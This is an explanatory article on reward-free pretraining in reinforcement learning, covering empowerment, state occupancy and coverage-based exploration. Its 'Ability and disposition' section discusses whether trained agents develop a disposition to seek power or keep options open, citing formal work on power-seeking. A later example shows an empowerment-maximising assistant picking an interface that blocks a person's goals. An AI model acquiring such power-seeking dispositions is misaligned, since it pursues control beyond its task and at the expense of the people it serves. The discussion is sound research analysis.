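# Reward-free exploration and skill discovery as preparation for unknown tasks

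## Preparing an agent before its reward is known

Reward-free pretraining means training an agent in an environment before giving it a task. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Designers usually fix the reward first, which often produces an agent that can do only one thing. Changing the reward then means starting again, which is wasteful when designers revise their rewards by trial and error. Sparse rewards also make learning difficult. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) includes the example of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent earns nothing until it finds an object or the way out of a room, so random action almost never produces a signal to learn from.

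*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) starts from the question of whether an agent can prepare for tasks that nobody can name in advance. Researchers have given at least four different answers to this question, all of which rely on the same few terms.

### A room with a late goal

An agent starts in the centre of a room of 25 cells, five by five. Its state is the cell it occupies. Its actions are to move up, down, left or right, or to wait, and moving into a wall leaves it where it was. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An environment like this, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, is called a Markov decision process.

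Now one corner is the goal, and reaching it gives a reward of 1. An episode is one run from start to finish, and here it ends when the agent reaches the goal or has made 20 moves. The return is the sum of the rewards in the episode, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, scales a reward that arrives after t moves by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a policy that reaches the corner in four moves has a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, while one that takes eight moves has a return of about 0.43. Discounting also keeps the return finite in tasks that never end, which *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats separately. At this discount, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards.

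In the reward-free version, the room is the same but has no goal at first. The agent can explore for as long as its designers allow, and then someone tells it which corner is the goal.

### The two-phase protocol

In the first phase, the agent acts and observes the resulting states but receives no task reward. Most learning algorithms still need some reward, so the designers usually supply an intrinsic reward computed from the agent's own experience. A simple example is a bonus for seldom-visited cells that shrinks each time the agent returns. A task reward, by contrast, is a fixed function of the environment and does not depend on what the agent has seen before. Aubret and colleagues compare a student who does mathematics homework out of interest with a classmate who does it for the grade.

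The second phase begins when the agent receives the reward of a downstream task. In the simplest form of the protocol, only the reward changes between the phases. For instance, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, pretrain agents in a grid world and then give them a goal cell. The agent then has a limited number of training steps to adapt to the reward. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, allow up to two million steps before the reward is revealed and 100,000 after it. The limit can also be zero, in which case the agent must produce a policy with no further training (zero-shot reinforcement learning).

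Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, study a strict theoretical version of this problem. Their agent collects episodes without reward, loses access to the environment, and must then compute a near-optimal policy from the stored data for any reward function, including one that an adversary picks. In an environment with S states, this exploration needs, in the worst case, S times as many episodes as learning a single reward given at the start. The room has 25 cells, so on that scaling it would take around 25 tasks before exploring once needed fewer episodes than learning each task separately. This is a rough estimate, since the bounds are worst-case rates and ignore constants, but it shows why the usual comparison needs care. Experimenters tend to compare a pretrained agent with one that starts the second phase from random weights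 with the same budget. That comparison leaves out the episodes used in the first phase, which seems fair only if interaction without reward is easy to collect or many tasks will share it.

What passes from one phase to the other varies a good deal between methods.

| Carried over | In the room | Use once the goal is known |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | A network that turns a cell into a choice of move | Starting behaviour for fine-tuning |
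| Value function | An estimate of future reward from each cell | A starting estimate, though usually one learned on the intrinsic reward |
| Features | A compact description of the cell or camera image | Input for a new policy |
| Model of the dynamics | A prediction of the next cell for each move | Planning or practice without taking a step |
| Stored dataset | A record of cells, moves and next cells | Offline training, once each entry has a reward |

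What an agent keeps after exploration affects how its later results can be interpreted. Laskin and colleagues carry over the weights of the policy, the value function and the image encoder, but discard the stored data. In the adaptation tests of *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) keep the dynamics model and the stored experience but restart the policy, the value function and the reward predictor from scratch, so any benefit in those tests cannot come from a retained policy. *Near-Optimal Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs with Plug-in Solver* (2021), a theoretical paper, keeps only the estimated model and gives the planner no access to the data used to estimate it.

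How the agent learns the reward also limits what is useful. An agent that is told the coordinates of the goal can go back through its records and mark every step that ended there, but if it can learn where the goal is only by reaching it, the old records contain no reward to find. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, regard the second situation as the usual one where rewards are sparse, so they concentrate on handing over a policy. Jin and colleagues see less of a problem. They argue that good exploration must visit every state and action of any importance many times anyway, and that this experience would be enough to learn the reward as well. But their argument concerns how much experience is necessary, and it does little to help an agent that gathered its experience before there was any reward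 to observe.

### Entropy, mutual information and state occupancy

Three quantities recur in the design of intrinsic rewards. The first, entropy, measures how uncertain an outcome is. For a variable X with probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and ten equally likely outcomes have an entropy of about 3.32 bits. If the agent stands in the centre of the room and picks one of the four directions at random, its next cell has an entropy of 2 bits. Belikov (2026) also works through this calculation in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*.

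Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. H(X | Y) is the entropy of X that remains once Y is known. In the room, the agent's move fully determines the next cell, so the mutual information between them is the full 2 bits. If the floor were ice and the agent slid to a random neighbouring cell whatever its move, the entropy of the next cell would still be 2 bits, but the mutual information would be zero because the agent would have no control over where it landed.

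State occupancy is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If an agent starts in the centre, steps right and stays there forever, its occupancy with γ = 0.9 is 0.1 for the centre and 0.9 for the cell on the right. Pratticò and colleagues interpret occupancy as the chance of finding the agent in each cell if it is stopped after a random number of steps, averaging nine when γ = 0.9. The entropy of an occupancy is one measure of state coverage, meaning how many states an agent visits and how evenly. For the agent that stays on the right, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. The maximum is 4.64 bits, for an agent that spends equal time in all 25 cells.

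When the reward depends only on the state, a policy's return multiplied by 1 − γ equals the sum over all states of occupancy times reward. If the cell on the right gives a reward of 1 per step, the waiting agent's return is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9. Multiplying by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives 0.9, which is the agent's occupancy of that cell. Occupancy depends only on the environment and the policy, so an agent can learn the occupancies of its policies before it knows the reward, then use them to calculate returns once the reward is given.

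### Four ways to prepare

The first proposal is to train the agent to seek control. It learns to head for states with high empowerment, meaning those from which its actions could carry the most information about what happens next. Schneider and colleagues use the resulting policy as the starting point for later tasks.

Another approach is to have the agent cover the states, so that it has already visited the place where the reward turns up or can soon get there. Pratticò and colleagues train for this directly by spreading the agent's visits across states, while curiosity methods do so indirectly by giving the agent a bonus for whatever it fails to predict.

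In a third line of work, the agent learns a set of skills, each selected by an extra input z to the policy. The skills differ enough that an observer can tell from the states the agent visits which skill it is using. Eysenbach and colleagues analyse the methods that learn such skills by maximising the mutual information between z and those states.

The last approach prepares the agent for any reward by training it to predict its future state visits under many policies, then weighting these predictions by the reward once it is known. This builds on the older idea of the successor representation, which *Predictive representations* (2024) describes along with its extensions.

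The borders are loose. Keller and colleagues, who compare 24 intrinsic rewards, note that some algorithms combine mechanisms from several families.

### Ability and disposition

An agent that can walk to any of the 25 cells by the end of the first phase has gained an ability. Whether it will later make a special effort to stay where it can reach all 25 is a separate question about its disposition.

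A small change to the room separates the ability from the disposition. Suppose two routes of equal length lead to the goal, but one has a one-way door that shuts off half the room behind the agent. Both routes are equally good for the current task, so an agent with only the ability may take either. An agent that reliably avoids the door shows option-keeping, which means it prefers states from which more outcomes remain reachable, beyond what its current task needs. The disposition can also exist without the ability, since a designer could reward an agent for avoiding one-way doors and never teach it to find a named corner.

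Researchers who evaluate AI systems also distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) presents a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities, or systematic tendencies in behaviour. One of its examples is a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides test items for 28 propensities, including a need for power, but its reported checks concern the items and do not yet measure any system. The natural way to let a pretrained agent "try" is to give it a reward and a budget for adapting. The two-phase protocol does this,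 so its scores are evidence of ability. Learning about the agent's disposition requires observing what it chooses when the task leaves the choice open.

An agent sometimes appears to keep its options open only because doing so helps with its current task, and this does not count as option-keeping. Suppose the goal appears only halfway through each episode and is equally likely to be in any cell. It is 2.4 moves away on average from the centre and 4 from a corner, so an agent rewarded only for reaching goals would do well to wait in the centre.

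Cases like this suggest how a real disposition might arise, but people disagree about whether it would. Some argue that training on many tasks reinforces whatever helps on most of them. Open positions help with many goals, much as money does. Aubret and colleagues report the idea that empowerment may explain why people want wealth, status and strength, since each widens what a person can do. Turner and co-authors formalise the usefulness of open positions as POWER, a state's average optimal value over a distribution of reward functions. On this view, an agent trained on enough tasks will lean towards open positions even when its current task gives it no reason to. One weakness appears in the room example. If the goal is visible from the first move and lies in the next corner along the wall, the direct route takes four moves and a detour through the centre takes eight, so the detour lowers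 the return from 0.66 to 0.43, and training on ordinary reward removes it. Whether the disposition arises seems to depend largely on how often the agent must act while something about the task is still unsettled.

Sceptics reply that the pretraining experiments show only that agents explore when rewarded for exploring. Keller and colleagues describe the reward function as the only mechanism that shapes behaviour in reinforcement learning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which maximising an intrinsic reward leads an agent away from informative exploration. A machine has an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between a mode that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and a mode that keeps a display running, where button presses change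 the digits by a rule the agent already knows. The display teaches the agent nothing, yet policies that maximise a bonus for surprise, for empowerment or, over a long enough run, for rare observations all choose it. The empowerment policy chooses it because that mode preserves the power to change a digit. These proofs cover perfect maximisers and don't establish what a learning algorithm would learn during training. The paper also identifies conditions under which intrinsic rewards do lead to informative exploration.

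Even if reward is all that shapes behaviour, as the sceptics hold, an agent could learn without a bonus to prefer positions that keep its options open, provided those positions lead to more reward across a set of ordinary tasks. Experiments that add a bonus cannot show whether this happens, because the bonus alone would explain the preference. A better test is to train an agent on many ordinary tasks, with no added term for novelty, coverage or control, and then see whether it avoids a one-way door when another route is equally short.

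## Maximising empowerment

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed control as a goal that would suit almost any agent. Engineers usually write a separate utility function, a formula that ranks situations, for each system and task, and they have to revise it whenever either changes. The drives of living things also look rather specific. Animals keep quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within limits, but what they regulate differs between species. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a single quantity that would apply everywhere and an agent could work out from its immediate surroundings.

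Very different creatures seek positions that let them do many things later, whatever they turn out to want. A high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, a person with money can take up more activities, and a good player of the board game Othello tries to keep many moves available. The advice for an agent with no particular task is "everything else being equal, keep your options open". *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) suggests that the drives to stay healthy and to lead a gang might also be cases of seeking control.

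Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) had earlier made the same point in *Empowerment*, using the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they don't decide this by imagining their whole lives with and without it. The researchers call this benefit preparedness. They suggest that evolution may have given animals a general drive towards it, because natural selection gives feedback too rarely to shape a response to every situation. They present this as a hypothesis that existing work doesn't settle. They also expect such a drive to help artificial agents with a range of goals, but leave open when it would help with a task that someone specifies later.

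The argument for maximising empowerment depends heavily on the phrase "everything else being equal". It supports using control as a tie-breaker, but gives no guidance on how much of a known good an agent should give up for more control. Before the task reward arrives, an agent has no known good to give up, so reward-free pretraining is probably the setting that suits the proposal best.

### Control in bits

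Empowerment treats the agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and the state that follows as the output. The capacity of a channel is the most information that any choice of inputs can send through it. The one-step empowerment of a state s is therefore

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(a; s′ | s)

where p(a) is a probability distribution over actions and s′ is the next state. Taking the maximum removes the agent's habits from the calculation. An agent that always waits has the same empowerment as a restless one in the same cell, because only what its actions could do matters. For a longer horizon, a sequence of n actions replaces the single action:

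Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, ..., aₙ) of I(a₁, ..., aₙ; sₙ | s)

In the usual version, the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance and looks only at the final state.

In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in n steps. In the room of 25 cells, an agent in the centre has five actions (four moves and waiting) that lead to five different cells, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls, so the agent can reach only three cells, and its empowerment is 1.58 bits.

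With two moves, the agent can reach 13 cells from the centre (3.70 bits) and 6 from the corner (2.58 bits). The 3.70 bits depends on the maximum in the formula. If the agent picked both moves at random from the centre, the information would be only 3.54 bits, because five of the 25 possible sequences return it to the centre. To get 3.70 bits, it must choose its sequences so that all 13 cells are equally likely.

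A state's empowerment doesn't depend on what the agent has done before. Unlike a novelty bonus, it doesn't fade, so the centre of the room still has an empowerment of 2.32 bits on the thousandth visit. Salge and colleagues therefore describe empowerment as answering the question of which state would be good to be in. They see it as a complement to curiosity, since an agent in a well-understood but highly empowered state has no reason to look further.

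### Computing it in small and large worlds

When actions have uncertain results, counting reachable states no longer measures empowerment, so researchers use the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for finding channel capacity. It starts by giving every action sequence equal probability. In each round, it measures how far each sequence's distribution of outcomes is from the average distribution under the current probabilities, then shifts probability towards the sequences that differ most. It repeats this until the estimate of capacity stops changing.

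The corner of the room shows how the update works, even though every action there has a certain outcome. With one move, all five actions start at a probability of 0.2. Three of them keep the agent in the corner, so that cell has a probability of 0.6, and the other two reachable cells have 0.2 each. The update divides each action's probability by the probability of its outcome, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Each of the three actions that stay in the corner falls to 1/9, and each of the two that leave it rises to 1/3. All three cells are now equally likely, and the information has risen from 1.37 bits to the maximum of 1.58 in one round.

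Unreliable moves lower empowerment even when the agent can reach the same number of cells. Suppose a move from the centre goes the intended way 80% of the time, slips left 10% of the time and slips right 10% of the time, while waiting always works. One-step empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to about 1.64. The best action distribution now assigns waiting a probability of about 32%, up from 20%, because only waiting has a certain result.

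Enumerating every action sequence quickly takes too much computation. An agent with five actions has 5ⁿ sequences of length n, which for 32 moves is about 2 × 10²². In a deterministic grid, a program can instead search outwards for reachable cells. For other cases, Salge and colleagues describe a method that keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and builds longer ones from their endpoints. In their 2014 paper, they instead estimate empowerment from a sparse sample of sequences. Where actions have linear effects with Gaussian noise, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) applies water-filling, a known solution that divides limited signal strength among the independent directions in which actions can move the sensed state.

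Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, made the calculation possible for agents that see camera images. Their method rests on writing mutual information the other way round, as the uncertainty about the actions before seeing the final state minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The second part is hard to compute exactly, so they train a neural network, the decoder q, to guess the action sequence from the first and last states. This gives a lower bound:

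I(a; s′ | s) ≥ H(a | s) + E[log q(a | s′, s)]

Here a is the action sequence, s′ is the final state and E[...] is an average over experience. The bound is exact if the decoder's probabilities match the true ones. An agent in the centre that picks its single move at random has an action entropy of 2.32 bits. A perfect decoder always identifies the move, so the bound is also 2.32 bits. If the decoder gives the correct move a probability of only one half, the bound drops by 1 bit to 1.32.

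Training alternates between two steps. The decoder learns from past experience which actions led to which states, and then a second network, the source, learns to favour action sequences that the decoder can recover while keeping its choices varied. A further output learns to approximate the resulting empowerment, so evaluating a new state takes one pass through a network. The method uses samples from the environment and does not require the transition probabilities. Mohamed and Rezende report that the resulting behaviour matches that of exact computation on problems small enough to compare.

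The drawback is that the size of the underestimate can vary from state to state. If the decoder has been trained on little data from one region, the bound there may be low even though the agent has plenty of control, and an agent that maximises the estimate could wrongly avoid that region. Other researchers have used the same kind of bound to learn skills, with the input z in place of the actions, and some have estimated empowerment for agents built on language models.

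### Pretraining on empowerment

Most of this work used empowerment to drive behaviour for its own sake or to help exploration while the agent was learning a task. Schneider and colleagues tested it as preparation for later tasks. They computed the empowerment of each cell in a grid world beforehand and used it as the intrinsic reward in episodes of 32 steps.

To avoid having to choose a horizon, they introduced discounted empowerment, which adds up the values for many horizons and gives longer ones less weight:

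E_λ(s) = Σₖ λᵏ Eₖ₊₁(s), for k from 0 to H

They set λ to 0.95 and H to 32. λ resembles the discount factor γ but is separate from it. In tests with the simplest learning algorithm, pretraining helped less when it used a single horizon that was too short or too long, while the value of λ made little difference.

The benefit depended heavily on that learning algorithm. The simplest, REINFORCE, runs an episode and makes the actions in it more likely in proportion to the return that followed. Its updates are noisy because the return also depends on luck. The actor-critic method reduces this noise by training a second network to estimate the value of each state. For both algorithms, the researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model separately on every possible goal, making 835 runs per algorithm, which works out to 167 goals with five random seeds.

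| Learning algorithm | Fine-tuning task | Effect of pretraining, compared with starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | One goal per run, agent given its own position | Clearly faster learning, and still faster when both agents use a baseline to reduce noise |
| Actor-critic | One goal per run, agent given its own position | Faster learning, by a smaller margin |
| PPO | Random goals, visible in an image | No clear gain and no harm |
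| DQN | Random goals, visible in an image | Gains in speed and final performance, which a figure caption calls comparatively minor |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a more refined actor-critic method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. DQN (deep Q-network) learns the value of each action from stored experience. Schneider and colleagues suspect that empowerment works somewhat like noise reduction, and so adds less to algorithms that already reduce noise. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments varied the task as well as the algorithm. The PPO and DQN agents learned from images and could see the goal, while the others had to find a fixed goal by reaching it. An agent that can see the goal may benefit less from a head start in exploring. Running PPO on the single-goal task would help separate the two explanations.

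Pretraining seems to add few steps per task when many tasks share it. For REINFORCE and actor-critic, pretraining took 16 million steps, as did fine-tuning for each goal. Spread over 167 goals, pretraining adds about 96,000 steps per goal, or 0.6% of the fine-tuning steps. But the agents received exact empowerment values that the researchers had calculated from the rules of the grid. An agent in an unfamiliar environment would first have to learn the environment's rules or train an estimator, and the step count doesn't include that work.

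In another test, the agent slipped sideways on 20% of its moves. REINFORCE agents pretrained on five-step empowerment again learned faster than agents without pretraining. All the paper's tests used grid worlds, where the goal is a cell and empowerment tracks how many cells the agent can reach. With two moves, an agent in the centre of the 25-cell room can reach 13 of the 25 goals, and an agent in the corner can reach 6. When moves are reliable and every cell is equally likely to be the goal, ranking positions by empowerment gives the same order as ranking them by the chance that the goal is within reach. Pretraining might help much less where the two rankings differ.

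### Having control and using it

Schneider and colleagues compared two policies that follow from the definition of empowerment. A capacity-achieving policy samples actions from the distribution that attains the maximum in the formula. In the room without slips, with one-step planning, it would choose evenly among the five actions in the centre and leave a corner with probability two thirds. It spreads over the states it can reach without aiming for the centre. A capacity-maximising policy uses each state's empowerment as its reward and moves to where empowerment is highest. In the same room, it goes to the centre and stays there.

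There seems to be a geometric reason to prefer the first policy. The capacity-achieving mix of actions minimises the distance between its average outcome and the furthest achievable outcome, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which quantifies how different two probability distributions are. In the centre of the room, an even mix over five cells is 2.32 bits from certainty about any one of them, while an uneven mix is further from certainty about its least likely cell. A policy in the middle should need less change on average to reach whatever the task requires. Eysenbach and co-authors developed this argument for policies that select among learned skills, and Schneider and colleagues leave open whether it applies to a single policy without skills.

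In the experiment, the capacity-maximising policy fine-tuned faster than the policy trained on the empowerment reward. Both beat REINFORCE from scratch on the deterministic grid. Part of the difference in speed could come from the training method, because the capacity-maximising policy learned by imitating actions sampled from the Blahut-Arimoto solution, while the other used reinforcement learning.

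One plausible reason for the result is that an agent that already tends towards the middle of the grid is closer to most goals and more likely to stumble on one. The comparison was always with an agent that had no pretraining, so it isn't enough to establish that empowerment in particular was responsible. A useful control would be an agent pretrained to walk to the centre, with a reward that depends only on its coordinates. The reported curves also average over all goals, which may hide losses on some of them. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek out a goal in a place where it has little control. Fine-tuning can correct this, but an agent that has learned to leave corners has to unlearn that habit when the goal is in one.

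### Why long horizons flatten the map

In a room where the agent can always go back, a longer horizon gives a worse measure of control.

| Moves allowed | From the centre | From a corner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 0.74 bits |
| 2 | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 1.12 bits |
| 4 | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 15 cells, 3.91 bits | 0.74 bits |
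| 8 | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 0 |

In eight moves, the agent can reach any cell in the room from any starting cell, so empowerment is the same everywhere and gives the agent no direction. Schneider and colleagues show the same effect on their own grid, where the empowerment map for 32 steps is mostly uniform. Salge and colleagues describe it for a maze of 100 cells with a horizon of 100 steps, and call it the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods too powerful for any position to matter to them. Unlimited perception would also make empowerment the same in every state. If the agent could sense every action it had ever taken, every sequence of actions would produce a different reading.

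Discounting restores the differences in score between cells by keeping the short horizons in the sum. With Schneider and colleagues' settings, the centre of the 25-cell room scores about 72.3 and a corner about 68.4. The whole difference comes from horizons of seven moves or fewer. The preference for the centre therefore reflects how quickly the agent can reach other cells, since it can eventually reach all of them from either position.

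The one-way door creates a difference in empowerment that remains even with a longer horizon. Suppose a wall cuts off the two right-hand columns, and its only door lets the agent in but not out. With a long enough horizon, the agent can reach all 25 cells from the left side, for 4.64 bits, but only 10 once it has gone through the door, for 3.32 bits. Empowerment is then uniform within each side and 1.32 bits lower on the right. An agent that maximises long-horizon empowerment therefore has no preference among the cells on the left, but has a reason to stay out of the right-hand side.

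Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death, the extreme case, as a state in which every action has the same effect. Empowerment is then zero, which gives the agent a reason to avoid predators. At long horizons, empowerment therefore differs between states only where the agent can lose something permanently or would need longer than the horizon to get it back. The measure is more useful in a world with traps than in one where every mistake is reversible, and experiments in open grids mostly test the value of being near things.

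An agent that maximises empowerment over a short horizon cannot take account of anything beyond it. This is less of a problem in simple mazes. Klyubin and colleagues found that cells with high ten-step empowerment in a ten-by-ten maze tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so a local calculation reflected a global property. Salge and colleagues caution that this relationship can fail where different parts of the world follow different rules, and that nobody has yet characterised when it holds.

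### Control over the wrong things

Empowerment depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an open grid and calculated five-step empowerment for an agent that could push it, changing only whether the agent could see the box. Without sight of the box, the agent had the same empowerment in every cell, 5.93 bits. Seeing the box raised this to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because the agent could then distinguish paths that ended in the same cell but left the box in different places.

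Defenders regard this as a strength because an agent has little use for control it can't perceive, and a designer can direct the agent's attention by choosing its sensors. Salge and colleagues give the example of using a location sensor to make an agent concentrate on moving around. In block-world simulations, they also found that agents with different bodies built different structures, suited to their abilities. But choosing the sensors means deciding in advance which parts of the world later tasks will involve, which conflicts with the aim of preparing for unknown tasks.

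*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which greater empowerment leaves a person unable to reach any of their possible goals. An AI assistant chooses between two interfaces for a person with four possible goals. The first blocks all four goals but lets the person flip seven switches unrelated to them. The second freezes the switches and lets the person reach every goal. Measured over whole three-step paths of states, the person's empowerment is 9 bits with the first interface and 3.70 bits with the second, so an assistant that maximises it would choose the first.

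A supporter of empowerment could call the switch example contrived, but the paper also tests random environments with no irrelevant switches. Every outcome is a possible goal, and the person always takes the action most likely to reach the current one. Across 1,000 environments of 50 states each, empowerment had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with a score that rises with the average chance of reaching a goal. This means the two measures put a random pair of states in the same order about 79% of the time. In 57.8% of environments, empowerment also picked the same best state as goal revelation, which measures how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens. Picking one of the 50 states at random would agree only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate this result when they liken it to a coin flip. Empowerment seems to be a fair guide to attainable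 goals when all outcomes matter equally, but the switch example shows that it can do badly when they don't.

### Potential control and actual variety

An alternative proposal rewards the agent for the entropy of its path, counting both its actions and the resulting states. This measures the variety the agent produces, while empowerment measures the control it could exercise. On the icy floor, where the agent slides at random, its empowerment is zero. Its path entropy in the centre is 4.32 bits per step, with 2.32 from a free choice of action and 2 from the ice. An agent rewarded for path entropy would therefore value the ice, although the ice makes it harder to do any task that requires being in a particular place.

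Path entropy also treats walls differently. In the deterministic room, the next state adds no entropy once the action is known, so choosing evenly among five actions gives 2.32 bits in every cell, including the corners. The agent has a reason to avoid corners only if the designers remove the moves that run into walls, which leaves three actions in a corner and reduces the entropy there to 1.58 bits.

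The case for path entropy is strongest where empowerment leads to inactivity. The capacity-maximising agent can stay in the centre of the room forever, keeping its options open without using them, and so collect little data about the rest of the room. Path entropy rewards movement at every step and doesn't require a separate search for the best action distribution in each state. Schneider and colleagues addressed the inactivity problem by partly combining the two ideas. They penalised policies with little randomness in their actions, during both pretraining and fine-tuning, so that the agent would still explore once it was given a goal.

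## Covering the state space

An agent that has tried every action in every state often enough has the data to plan for any task in that environment. Coverage is therefore useful preparation, and the designer doesn't have to decide in advance which kinds of control will matter. Maximising empowerment, by contrast, can keep an agent waiting in the centre of the room, and Belikov notes that an agent can likewise keep its next state varied while staying within a small area. An agent that aims for coverage has to leave the places it knows, even for places where it has less control.

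### Why random actions fail

The simplest way to cover an environment is to act at random, which works in some environments. In a corridor of 21 cells, an agent that starts at one end and steps left or right at random needs 420 moves on average to reach the other end.

Now suppose that in each cell one of the two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. A random agent has to pick the right action 20 times in a row, which takes 2,097,150 moves on average. An agent that remembers what it has tried needs at most 230. At worst, it tries the wrong action first in each new cell, walks from the start back to that cell, and then takes the other action.

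Jin and colleagues observed in 2020 that nearly all standard algorithms in practical use relied on simple randomisation or a variant of it. Running many copies of the agent doesn't necessarily help. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) constructs an environment where A3C, a well-known algorithm that trains several copies in parallel, needs 2ᴴ learning phases before it receives any reward, where H is the length of an episode. For 20-step episodes, that is about a million phases. The paper's method learns the environment in H phases, using a number of agents that grows only polynomially.

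### Substitutes for counting visits

A bonus for rarely visited cells works in a small room, where the agent can count its visits. A robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so nearly every count would stay at one. Practical methods therefore replace the count with another measure of how unfamiliar a state is.

The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which Pathak and co-authors introduced in 2017, rewards the agent for prediction error. An encoder φ turns each observation into a short list of features. An inverse model guesses the agent's action from the features before and after it. Training it pushes the encoder to keep information about whatever the agent's actions affect. A forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The reward is proportional to the squared error of that prediction, ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², so it fades as the forward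 model improves.

Random network distillation (RND), from Burda and co-authors, uses two neural networks that both take the current observation as input. The first has random weights that never change. The second is trained on the states the agent visits to predict the first network's output, not what happens next. The reward is the second network's prediction error, which is small on familiar states and usually large on states unlike any that network has trained on.

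Pathak and co-authors later proposed rewarding disagreement between models. Several forward models with different initial weights learn from the agent's experience, and the reward is the variance of their predictions. The predictions tend to agree where the agent has collected plenty of data, so the reward there is usually low.

The remaining approach estimates the entropy of the visited states from the distances between them. Active pre-training (APT), by Liu and Abbeel (2021), encodes each state as a point z and finds its k nearest neighbours z₁, ..., z_k among a sample of stored states. In a commonly used form, the reward is

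r(s) = log(1 + (1/k) Σⱼ ‖z − zⱼ‖)

Entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the density of visits around a state. If the nearest stored states are far away, the density must be low, so a large distance can stand in for a large −log p. With k = 3 and neighbours at distances of 1, 1 and 2, the mean distance is 4/3 and the reward is ln(1 + 4/3) ≈ 0.85. With neighbours at 6, 7 and 8, the reward is ln(1 + 7) ≈ 2.08. Adding 1 inside the logarithm stops the reward from falling towards minus infinity when a state almost repeats an earlier one.

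Distances between states are useful only if the encoder places similar states close together. APT trains its encoder to recognise altered copies of the same image. ProtoRL, by Yarats and co-authors (2021), learns a set of prototypes, or representative points, together with the encoder. It uses the prototypes to select a varied sample of states, then rewards the agent based on its distance to the k-th nearest state in that sample.

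### Spreading visits evenly

These bonuses all encourage new experience, but none of them states what good coverage would look like. Hazan and co-authors (2019) defined a target directly. They look for the policy π whose state occupancy d has the highest entropy:

max over π of H(d_π)

No fixed reward on states will reliably make an agent cover the states evenly. Any fixed reward has an optimal policy that never randomises, and in the room such a policy soon settles in one cell or repeats a loop. Covering the states evenly may require a mixture of policies. If one policy always stays in the left-hand corner and another always stays in the right-hand corner, each policy's distribution over states has an entropy of zero, while an even mixture of the two has an entropy of 1 bit.

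The method therefore updates its reward each round. It estimates d(s), the state occupancy of the mixture of policies found so far, and sets the reward of each state to roughly −log d(s), so the states that the mixture visits least have the highest reward. It then trains a new policy on that reward and adds it to the mixture with a small weight.

State marginal matching, by Lee and co-authors (2019), generalises the target to any distribution p*(s) the designer chooses. The agent minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from its own occupancy d(s) to p*(s), so its reward is log p*(s) − log d(s). With a uniform target, this is the same as maximising entropy. The occupancy of the earlier agent that steps right and stays there diverges from a uniform target by 4.17 bits. A designer who knows something about the later tasks can raise p* where those tasks are likely to be, or lower it where the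 agent shouldn't go.

One weakness of entropy as a measure of readiness is that it barely falls when an agent misses a single state. An agent that spreads its visits evenly over 24 of 25 cells has an entropy of 4.58 bits, against a maximum of 4.64, but if the goal is in the remaining cell, the agent has no data on that cell. Jin and colleagues show that an exact maximiser of entropy would cover the environment well, but that an approximate one needs an error of around 1/S to do so, where S is the number of states. They calculate that this requirement makes the number of episodes grow with S⁵.

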